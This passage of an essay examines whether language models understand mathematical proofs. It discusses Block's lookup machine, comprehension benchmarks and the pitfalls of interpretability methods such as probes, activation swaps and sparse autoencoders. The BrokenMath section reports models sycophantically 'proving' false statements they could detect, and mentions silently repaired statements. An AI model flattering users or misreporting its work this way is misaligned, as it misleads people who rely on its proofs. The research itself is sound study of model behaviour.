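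This argument goes further than Avigad does. He contrasts accounts of thinking that describe outward behavior with accounts that describe the mental representations behind it, and places his own nearer the second kind. He wants to describe the reasoning that leads to an answer, in terms that could apply to a brain or a network. So one can accept that understanding consists of abilities and still doubt that a set of correct answers establishes that a model has them.

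### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

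This machine could discuss Zagier's proof for an hour and explain what goes wrong for 21. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. But if Martians talked and acted like us, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent just because they processed information differently.

Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to that claim only has to be possible. A defender of the claim could add that the machine must produce its sensible answers without a search through exponentially many possibilities. Block replies that this is a condition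 on what happens inside the machine, and he was arguing that such a condition is needed.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That reply requires some difference in behavior, but Block designed the machine so that no question within the hour would reveal one. His argument seems to succeed against the claim that good answers *guarantee* understanding, but it leaves open how much evidence good answers provide about understanding in real systems.

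Tests of a model's answers provide quite a lot of evidence of understanding when the model proves new theorems. Block's machine could give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if its programmers had already found one, or had included one by luck. Block says that if people built a machine that learned and solved problems by general principles, its intelligence would be its own.

New results can still be close to old ones. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, 2026) gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model. About 60% of the passing counterexamples from the first two rounds were objects that a specialist would routinely try. Some worked only because the conjecture left out a condition that its authors had probably taken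 for granted. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra Pro typically needed less obvious constructions or longer arguments. But even the routine cases aren't lookups in Block's sense, because the model had to work out that a particular standard example refuted a new conjecture.

Textbooks and websites answer most of the questions people ask about famous proofs such as Euclid's or Zagier's, and those answers are probably in a model's training data. Block's machine, a poor picture of a model that settles an open problem, is therefore a much better picture of one that explains why Euclid adds 1.

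### Questions for someone who has read a proof

Researchers in mathematics education have a framework for deciding what to ask. Mejía Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, distinguished seven aspects of understanding a proof, and each suggests questions. Here they are applied to Euclid's proof, where N is the product of the listed primes plus 1:

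| Aspect | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What are the prime factors of 12? | 2 and 3. |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof claim that N is prime? | No, only that N has a prime factor. |
| Justification | Why does no listed prime divide N? | Each leaves remainder 1. |
| Main idea | What is the proof's strategy, in one sentence? | Build a number that no prime on the list divides. |
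| Modular structure | Which fact could you prove separately? | Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. |
| Transfer | Do infinitely many primes leave remainder 2 when divided by 3? | Yes. Multiply the product of the listed ones by 3 and subtract 1. |
| Examples | What does the proof give for the list 2, 3, 7? | N = 43, a new prime. |

A careful line-by-line checker could answer the questions about terms and justification. The questions about the main idea and modular structure are close to asking for Hamami and Morris's plan, and the transfer question tests one of Avigad's more demanding abilities. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) points out that the transfer question also goes beyond the proof.

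Students find such questions fairly hard. According to *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), the average score on a multiple-choice set for a third-year analysis course was about 75%. People can also do better on one aspect of understanding than on another. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a 2011 finding that students who read proofs organized around their structure discussed the key ideas better, but did slightly worse on other aspects. The other aspects therefore still need testing when someone scores high on one.

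A model's answers to the questions in the table would be weak evidence, because Euclid's proof is in so many books. Its answers to the same seven kinds of question about a proof published last week would be much more informative.

### Finding the idea behind a solution

In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can both solve a problem and state the idea that makes it solvable. They used 182 hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. For each problem, GPT-5.4 drafted a statement of the key idea from a full solution, and three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the draft.

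One problem is to find the group of symmetries of the number system generated by √2, √3 and γ = √((2 + √2)(3 + √3)). A symmetry is a replacement, such as replacing i with −i, that keeps every sum and product correct. Replacing √2 with −√2 multiplies γ² by (√2 − 1)². Because this factor is a perfect square, the replacement can be extended to γ by multiplying γ by √2 − 1. Doing this twice turns γ into −γ instead of restoring it. The same happens with √3, and making the two replacements in the opposite order changes the sign of the result.

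These facts determine the group, which has eight members and is called the quaternion group. The full solution takes about a page. The key idea is that each replacement multiplies γ² by a perfect square, so it extends to γ, and that we can then identify the group from how many times each symmetry must be applied to get back to the start and whether the order in which we apply them matters.

Xing and colleagues gave 12 models four tasks: state the key idea from the problem alone, solve the problem, state the key idea after reading a correct solution, and solve the problem after being told the key idea. These are the success rates of five of the models:

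| Model | States idea from problem | Solves problem | States idea from solution | Solves problem given idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 67% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59% | 51% | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 53% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7% | 26% | 71% | 56% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 6% | 18% | 65% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 also graded the stated ideas, with the formula

score = V · g · (0.6 + 0.4m).

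The grade V is 1 if the answer states a real idea and 0 if it gives only general advice such as "use induction". The other two grades, g for identifying the essential structure and m for explaining how it leads to a solution, can each be 0, ½ or 1. A score of 0.8 passes, which requires full marks for the structure and at least half marks for the explanation. On 200 sampled answers, human graders agreed with GPT-5.4 95.5% of the time.

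The perfect score for stating ideas from solutions is what we would expect from a reader who understands, but a good summarizer might do nearly as well, because a well-written solution often makes its main idea obvious. Stating the idea from the problem alone is a harder test. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B solve about equally many problems, but GPT-5.4 mini is more than twice as likely to state the idea in advance. Part of this gap could come from the test itself, since GPT-5.4 drafted the reference ideas and graded the answers, and may favor its own model family's phrasing.

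The timing of the question matters too, because a test given at the start can miss an idea the model reaches later. Xing and colleagues looked at problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved even though it had failed to state the key idea when asked at the start. In most of these, the idea appeared about a quarter of the way through the model's written reasoning, and it was rarely missing altogether.

Xing and colleagues also compared two kinds of help that GPT-5.4 wrote from the problem alone. A step-by-step plan raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 53% to 56%, while a statement of the key idea raised it to 65%. This result fits Hamami and Morris's view that a reader needs the reasoning behind a plan as well as its steps.

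Training can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at stating the key ideas. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B learned from a copy of itself that had access to the key ideas. Afterwards it solved ten more of the 182 problems, but could state the key ideas of only two more. It may have started to use ideas it couldn't put into words, as skilled people often do, or it may have picked up better working habits that had little to do with the ideas. The numbers are small, and we can't tell from its answers which explanation is right.

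### Right about the truth, wrong about the reason

Cázares, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Mechanism-level routing failure in LLMs over Lean-verified algebraic structures*, asked models to name the kind of argument behind each of 22 short algebraic statements without proving it. Lean had verified the statements, and the models chose from 13 labels. The model gpt-oss-120b picked the right label 80.3% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 68.2%. A hint drawn from the Lean proof raised these figures to 90.9% and 81.8%.

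Many of the mistakes involved the Chinese remainder theorem. It implies, for example, that arithmetic modulo 21 works like arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 7 done side by side, because 3 and 7 have no common factor. In 7 of 12 attempts at statements that depend on this theorem, gpt-oss-120b chose "ring equivalence", which means that two number systems have the same arithmetic. This fairly describes what the statements say, but it leaves out the theorem that proves them.

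Llama judged whether the statements were true with 95.5% accuracy, so it was often right that a statement was true or false but wrong about why. This evidence is limited, because the three runs of each question used identical settings, which effectively leaves only 22 data points per model, and some of the labels overlap. Both models are also much weaker than the best current ones, and gpt-oss-120b always chose the right label on six further statements.

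### Exams written for people

Teachers can rely on short exams because students misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Suppose students only misunderstand "prime number" by counting 1, leaving out 2, or including every odd number above 1. Then a teacher only has to ask whether 1, 2 and 9 are prime, because a student who gets all three right must have the correct concept.

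Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In symbols, let F be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, and f* the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*,

and no smaller part of S would do. A model may have an interpretation that isn't in F. It could answer correctly about 1, 2 and 9 and still think that every number above 1,000 that ends in 7 is prime. An exam with this keystone would then pass a model that lacks the concept.

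In a test on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples. They also gave wrong answers to a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but supplied a word that didn't rhyme and then said, correctly, that it didn't.

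These results weaken the comparison with teachers, but less than they might seem to. A definition probably isn't a keystone even for people. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a group and then fail to recognize one, which is why Avigad expects a range of abilities. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts came from pure mathematics. But whatever the scores, we need some reason to think that a model's possible mistakes resemble ours before we treat a human exam as a test of the model.

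### "Proofs" of false statements

A reader who understands a proof should notice when a similar-looking claim is false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. GPT-5 did best, but it "proved" 28.5% of the false statements. Gemini 3 Pro "proved" 33.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1%.

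Mathematical ability explains some of this. On the problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false versions if it had solved the original, and 47.2% if it hadn't. But the errors on problems it could solve need another explanation.

Petrov and colleagues attribute much of the failure to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. Qwen3-4B "proved" 55.5% of the false statements when asked, and when asked to prove the opposite of each one, it tried to in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the model follows instructions, but a model that couldn't tell which statement was true would do the same. Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which they told models to check a statement before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false "proofs" fell from 70% to about 36%. It could evidently detect many of the errors but didn't unless told to look, so failing a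 test, like passing one, can leave it unclear whether a model understands.

A successor test, BrokenArXiv, uses new research papers every month. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model scores 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for silently repairing it, 2 for admitting to a change or to an incomplete proof, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. This scale is reasonable for measuring honesty, but a test of understanding might rank the answers differently. A model that silently repairs the statement and proves the result is not fully candid, but it may have recognized exactly what the argument can support.

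### Familiar and unfamiliar mathematics

Some of what looks like a grasp of an argument may be knowledge of the field. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun (2026) had a model judge 21 research-level proofs, ten of which were flawed. In an ordinary check, it caught eight of the ten. The two it missed rested on rigorous-looking but false claims about mathematics it didn't know well. When Sun made the model spell out each step and justify every outside fact, it caught all ten but also failed to accept three valid proofs, because it didn't know conventions that specialists take for granted.

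Researchers can reduce the role of familiarity by inventing a notation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proof tasks in a formal language that was new to the models. The models' reasoning on the simpler problems was largely sound, but they made syntax errors even though the prompt included examples. A low score could therefore reflect poor reasoning or only errors in syntax. It is probably better to keep ordinary notation and change the mathematics, as the question about primes that leave remainder 2 does.

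None of these comprehension tests included the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Such a model would probably score much better than the older models on most of the comprehension tests. If so, the evidence that models misapply concepts they can define would be out of date, but we would still have to ask how much familiarity explained the high scores.

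### What activations could add

A model that has passed every test so far may still lack the ability being tested, because an ability covers endlessly many cases and tests sample only a few. The question therefore stays open even for a defender of the argument from abilities. We can generalize from a sample of a student's answers because we know how people go wrong, but for a model we need some other basis, and knowing what produces its answers could provide one.

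A model might be asked whether n² + kn is always even for a particular coefficient k. If experiments showed that the model answers by using the parity of k, we could expect it to be right about coefficients that nobody has tried. If they showed that it recognizes particular coefficients from its training, we should expect mistakes on others. So even someone who thinks understanding is just ability has a reason to study the model's activations.

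Researchers could also use activations to test whether a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. A model can give a correct explanation that it learned from books and didn't use, much as Claude described the school method of addition after adding in another way. If a model says that n² + 3n is even because 3 is odd, researchers could change the parity of 3 encoded in its activations and see whether its conclusion changes to match. If the conclusion stays the same while the model can still recite the reason, the explanation probably doesn't describe what the model computed, though it might still be a good explanation that the model understands.

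Tests of answers could also supply labels for such experiments. BrokenMath pairs each false statement with the correct version of the problem. Researchers could train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using pairs in which the model caught the error, and then apply it to false statements that the model "proved". If the probe classifies those as false too, and strengthening the feature it detects makes the model object to them, the model probably represented the error and went along with the user anyway. If the probe doesn't classify them as false, the model may not have noticed the error, or the probe may have missed the relevant feature. To make sure the probe doesn't just detect implausible claims, researchers should include surprising but true statements.

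The tasks that Xing and colleagues designed could help researchers detect ideas that a model uses but can't state. They sorted the key ideas into ten types, such as finding a quantity that stays the same or rewriting the problem in a different form. Researchers could train a probe to recognize these types on problems where a model stated the idea and found the solution, then try it on problems that the model solved without stating the idea. If the probe identifies the right type early in the solution, and removing the corresponding feature prevents the model from solving those problems but not others, the model was probably using the idea. Running the same test before and after training could show whether Qwen3.5-9B had learned to use more ideas or had only improved its working habits.

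Labels based on a model's answers are also unreliable where the answers are poor evidence of understanding. If a model states the right idea mainly for well-known problems, a probe trained on its successes may learn to recognize well-known problems instead of understanding. To avoid this, researchers would need familiar and unfamiliar problems among both the successes and the failures, or problems that appeared only after the model's training ended.

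## Can evidence from activations show understanding?

Experiments on activations can mislead, even though they are meant to help when a model's answers leave us unsure what it understands. Researchers have found several ways to get a positive result from a network that doesn't do what the result suggests, and most of these could affect the tests proposed here for proofs.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

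A probe may score highly because of what it learned in training rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Their remedy is to give the probe a second, meaningless task. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, using 45 categories and the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned every word a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared. "The" might count as a verb in every sentence, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its category. Hewitt and Liang define

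selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have memorized most of its answers. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks more important. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Researchers looking for where a model represents a subgoal could therefore pick the wrong layer if they consider only accuracy.

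For the theorem about n² + kn, a control task could color each k by its last digit, with a coin flip deciding whether each digit is red or blue. For example, 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 might be red and the others blue. A probe that computes parity from a copy of the last digit will learn the colors just as easily, even for coefficients that weren't in its training data. If a probe is much better at parity than at colors, the activations probably group the odd digits together.

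Low selectivity is harder to interpret because a model might encode both the digit and its parity, and a probe would then do well on both tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on random categories, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although another test had suggested it was the most selective method compared. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task always comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorization.

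These criticisms concern how to build the control, and a control is still needed. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with a rival criterion in English, French and Spanish and found that the two largely agreed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. This measure changes less than accuracy does when researchers adjust the probe's settings.

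Researchers can test whether a probe has learned the task by itself. These tests don't show that the model uses what the probe finds, as Shalev Merin's experiments with capitals and arithmetic made clear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that probing studies produced a rich catalog of information in activations, but that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of that information shows.

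### A translation that fits any network

The usual way to test for use is to swap activations and compare the effects with a description's predictions. That requires a translation between the activations and the variables in the description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this translation can be as complicated as we like, any description of a task fits any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

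- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the description.
- The network gives the right answers.

Most of these seem mild for a language model. An example shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose a description says that a model decides whether n² + kn is even from the parities of n and n + k. The activations identify the input, so the translation can extract n = 1 and k = 3 from them, compute the parities itself and label the activations to match. After a swap, it can select activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The translation has then done the reasoning that the description attributes to the model, much as the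 programmers of Block's machine had done its thinking in advance.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The description had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complicated translation, the description scored 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

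One good reply is to allow only simple translations. With linear ones, the description's score stayed low early in training and rose roughly as the model learned the task. Another good reply is to test the translation on new material. The complicated translation failed on sentences with names the researchers hadn't used to fit it, so it had probably memorized the names they did use.

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements a description depends on which translations we allow. They connect this problem to the objection, made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that a naive account of computation makes it trivially easy for a physical system to count as carrying out a given computation. Geiger and colleagues think we should choose translations according to what we want an explanation to do, and suggest looking at generalization and prediction. That seems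 sensible, but it doesn't yet give us a rule for choosing them. Sutter and colleagues say their results may incline us towards linear translations, but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

### Linear translations can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, shows that the restriction to linear translations isn't enough. It describes swaps that seem to reveal a feature by connecting two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output.

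Suppose two numbers in a model's activations matter when it adds 27 and 64. The first, d, is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more, so that there is a 1 to carry, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the model uses d. The model adds the second number, s, to its answer, and s happens to be 0 here. Now describe the same activations with two new numbers:

u = d and v = s − 10d.

This translation is linear, and we can reverse it with d = u and s = v + 10u. For 27 + 64 there is a carry, so u = 1 and v = −10. For 18 + 11 there is no carry, so u = 0 and v = 0. If we copy u from the second sum into the first, we get u = 0 and v = −10. Translating back gives s = −10, and the model's answer falls from 91 to 81. We would expect this result if u were the carry and the model used it. But the answer fell by 10 because we put a 10 in the translation. If we had used 7 instead, the answer would have fallen to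 84.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar case when studying two-digit sums in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with simple rotations of the activations. A slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it, since swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But when the team removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using those directions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one.

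The arrangement of the activations was another clue. In the genuine case, where the model chose between a singular and a plural verb, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the addition case, however, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

For the factor proof, a successful swap of "the factors differ in parity" isn't enough. Removing the feature should also make the model worse at judging n² + kn. If it doesn't, the swap has probably given the model a connection it doesn't normally have.

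### Many explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations may pass every test, even if the tests are sound. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks and counted the explanations that met the field's usual standards.

Their main example is XOR. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 exactly when they differ. If 1 stands for odd and 0 for even, computing XOR answers the question at the center of the factor proof, which is whether n and n + k differ in parity. One way to answer it is to check that at least one number is odd and that they aren't both odd. Another is to check whether the first is odd and the second even, or the reverse.

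Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that could each do the task perfectly alone, and on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. They also started with two candidate methods for doing the task and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had the effects each method predicted. Both methods got perfect scores, and there were 159 successful ways to match them to the neurons.

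As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less room for redundant parts.

The problem may disappear in models larger than these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues answer that someone would have to show why it should. They add that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without being the only one. That is reasonable in engineering, but it helps less here. If the model uses the characterizing property according to one explanation and something else according to another, we can't conclude that the model understands the factor proof in Steiner's sense.

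We may not need a unique explanation, though. If every explanation that passes includes the parity of the two factors, we can conclude that the model uses that parity, even if we don't know in what order it does the remaining steps. An experimenter should look for the best explanation that leaves the property out and report how well it performs. In the group-operation networks, researchers settled a similar dispute partly by finding structure that both earlier explanations had described.

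### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" shows

Researchers find many of the features they report, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, by training a second network to imitate part of the model. The model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The second network has many more units, with only a few active at once, and its units are easier to label. It can be a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces a layer's activations, or a transcoder, which reproduces the output that one component of the model computes from its input.

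Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether we can trust the labels when someone rephrases the input. They tested stand-ins for five families of small open models. In the mildest test they replaced one word with a synonym, and in the strongest a language model rewrote the whole sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after with the formula

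overlap = (features in both lists) / (features in either list).

If the lists share 10 features, for instance, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, substituting one synonym could reduce the overlap in the worst layer to 0.27 (eight or nine shared features), and a full rewrite reduced it to 0.05 (about two). The other stand-ins did better, with worst-layer overlaps of 0.37 to 0.70 after one synonym and 0.12 to 0.38 after a rewrite.

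Their most striking example is a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff considered paraphrases, such as changing "someone" to "somebody", and searched all the blends of the resulting activations for the one that most suppressed those four features. In that blend, all four dropped out of the top eight. This is a worst case that may never occur, because a blend of activations from several sentences need not match what any actual sentence produces.

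The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee. For a given region of activations around a sentence, its method calculates a number δ and proves that the stand-in's output never differs from the original's by more than δ in any coordinate. The steps it adds to existing verification methods were checked in Lean. The guarantee covers one layer at a time and only the chosen region. Most of the results are for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the regions are still too small to combine the layers' guarantees into one for the whole model.

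In GPT-2, both the proven limit on the error and the largest errors the researchers could produce rose in later layers, so the rise wasn't just due to a cautious proof method. Retraining one sparse autoencoder reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive every change in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the model, because GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

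The title overstates what the paper shows. The results are about stand-ins, so they don't directly apply to a probe or a swap that uses the model's own activations. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that such methods exist, but say that direct circuit tracing doesn't yet scale to the largest models. They also cite findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and that those trained on random networks get similar interpretability scores.

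These results matter for testing models on reworded proofs. Suppose a feature labeled "two cases" disappears when "whole number" becomes "integer". The model may no longer represent the proof's plan, or the stand-in may have failed to imitate the model. To tell these apart, researchers could find the plan in the model's own activations and check whether swapping those activations has the same effect with both wordings. Researchers can still use stand-ins to decide what to look for.

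### The case for explanations inside networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are much more optimistic. They argue that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that its internal structure reflects them. In their view, this structure is an implicit explanation of the network's behavior that researchers can extract, and each network has only one such explanation for a given range of inputs, even if our account of it depends on our concepts and on how much precision we need.

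On their definition, a valid mechanistic explanation must meet four conditions. It must be about the network itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that really exist, not convenient fictions. It must give the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. And it must be falsifiable by experiment.

These conditions deal with some of the objections quite well. A probe's success alone doesn't describe a cause. A parasite feature isn't part of the causal chain that normally produces the answer. An unrestricted translation makes a description impossible to refute, and Gupta and Pruthi have the same worry about claims that a model tracks states. The view also suggests a useful control, a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method extracts the same explanation from it, the method is at fault.

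Even with these conditions, checking that an explanation matches a network's internal steps requires a translation between "n is odd" and a list of activations, so we again have to decide which translations to allow. If one true explanation exists, we also need a way to pick it out from thousands that pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rely on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the methods such networks learn. They say their project would be intractable without it.

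Their view leaves a further gap when applied to proofs, because an explanation of why a network answers "even" isn't necessarily an explanation of why n² + 3n is even. If a model has memorized the answer, we can explain its behavior completely by describing the retrieval, without explaining anything about the theorem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that networks sometimes memorize or use unreliable shortcuts. After extracting the explanation, we therefore still have to check whether it contains the property, symmetry or plan that the philosophical accounts require.

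### Where is the argument?

Requiring an explanation to be about the network itself raises another problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model, which gives probabilities for the next piece of text, from a system, which may combine the model with tools, repeated attempts or other models. They warn that explaining the model may not explain what the system does. A feature in the model might only point to work done in another part of the system.

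The simplest case is a goal written in the model's reasoning text. Suppose a model writes "I need two factors of different parity" and factors n² + 3n a thousand words later. Its activations during the factoring may contain little more than a reference to the earlier sentence. A researcher who examined only those activations would miss the goal, although the model can still use it by attending to the earlier words.

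The researcher could edit the sentence so that it asks for three factors with different remainders on division by 3, and see whether the later steps change accordingly. In another run, they could leave the sentence unchanged and change the activations at its words. They could also delete the sentence and see whether the model still pursues the goal. We can read the text we edit, so edits to text don't depend on a translation that could be abused. But reading the text isn't enough, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed.

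Repeated attempts can also produce a proof that looks purposeful even though no goal guided the model's choices. For example, a model might rewrite n² + 3n in one of ten ways at random, of which only n(n + 3) leads to a proof. If a system keeps trying until Lean accepts the result, the chance of success within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To detect this, researchers would have to run many attempts with different goals and see whether the model's choices shift, instead of studying only the attempt that worked.

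When several agents share the work, perhaps none of them has the whole plan. One agent may divide the theorem into parts and assign another to show that n or n + 3 is even. The second agent can do this without knowing why the result is needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such systems to flocks of birds and markets, which are hard to understand by studying their members one by one.

Whether to test the model alone or the whole system depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model understands a proof, the fairest test is to give it the finished proof in a new session, without the notes or the other agents, and examine its activations across the whole text. If the claim is about the system, the plan might also be in its reasoning text, saved notes or messages, so researchers should intervene on those too.

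We need to limit what counts as part of the system, or it will include every tool it uses. One option is to include a part only if changing what it records about the plan changes the later steps in the predicted way. A shared list of subgoals would then count, but Lean would not, because replacing it with another correct checker should leave the plan unchanged. On this approach, a group of agents could pass as a whole even if every member fails alone, and researchers shouldn't credit the model with what only the group can do.

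### Which requirements survive?

To understand a mathematical argument, a model must encode the relevant structure in its activations, but finding that structure is only a first step toward showing understanding. To test for it, researchers need a simple probe, a control task and theorems that weren't used to train the probe. A failed probe is weak evidence that the structure is missing.

Tests of whether the model uses the structure need the most restrictions. Researchers should choose the class of translations in advance, fit the translation on some theorems, and test it on others. The translation should fail on a network with random weights. Swapping the feature should change the model's conclusion, and removing it should impair its performance. The best rival description that omits the feature should do clearly worse. When comparing matched proofs, researchers should use the same translation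 for both, since fitting a new one to each could create or hide a difference.

Transfer to new theorems is not only a sign of understanding but also a condition for trusting the other evidence, because the most misleading translation failed on unfamiliar names. The new theorems should differ in more than their numbers.

The distinction between following a proof's plan and checking its validity still holds despite these objections, but they make it harder to demonstrate. Researchers have to rule out the obvious alternative, that the model only checks each step. They can test this using proofs with valid but pointless steps, provided the result still holds in the model's own activations, and not just in a stand-in, when the proofs are reworded.

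For a model that writes out its reasoning, the requirement should be that the structure is present before the finished proof spells it out. A plan in the reasoning counts if later steps depend on it. Evidence from before the reasoning mentions the plan is needed only to support a claim that the model forms the plan internally.

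## Do accounts written for human mathematicians apply to models?

Even if researchers could tell exactly what a model represents while it follows a proof, they would still be comparing the model with accounts that philosophers wrote for people. Someone could accept all the measurements and still deny that they have anything to do with understanding.

### Explanatory for whom?

Research mathematicians largely agree about which proofs explain a result, but they also have similar memory and training, so their agreement might partly reflect what suits a human reader.

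Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length, relative to a library of definitions and results the reader already has. Letovsky thinks other virtues, such as elegance and symmetry, often come down to making a proof shorter. Suppose the expansion proof about sums of two squares takes 10 lines, while the norm proof takes 2 lines plus 30 lines introducing the Gaussian integers. The norm proof is then shorter for a reader who already knows the Gaussian integers (2 lines against 10) but longer for a beginner (32 against 10). If the same 30 lines also shorten four similar proofs by as much, the beginner needs 40 lines for all five theorems instead of 50.

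A model has different background knowledge and different limits from a human mathematician. The 1976 proof of the four-color theorem divides the problem into 1,482 cases, which most people consider too many for anyone to check by hand. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, aren't entirely convinced, noting that the phone game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. A model might take in 1,482 cases as easily as a person takes in two.

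That wouldn't necessarily tell the model why four colors are enough, because a better memory makes a proof easier to take in but doesn't give its cases a common reason. The model could be in the same position as a reader who follows both cases of the proof that n² + 3n is even and still suspects a coincidence.

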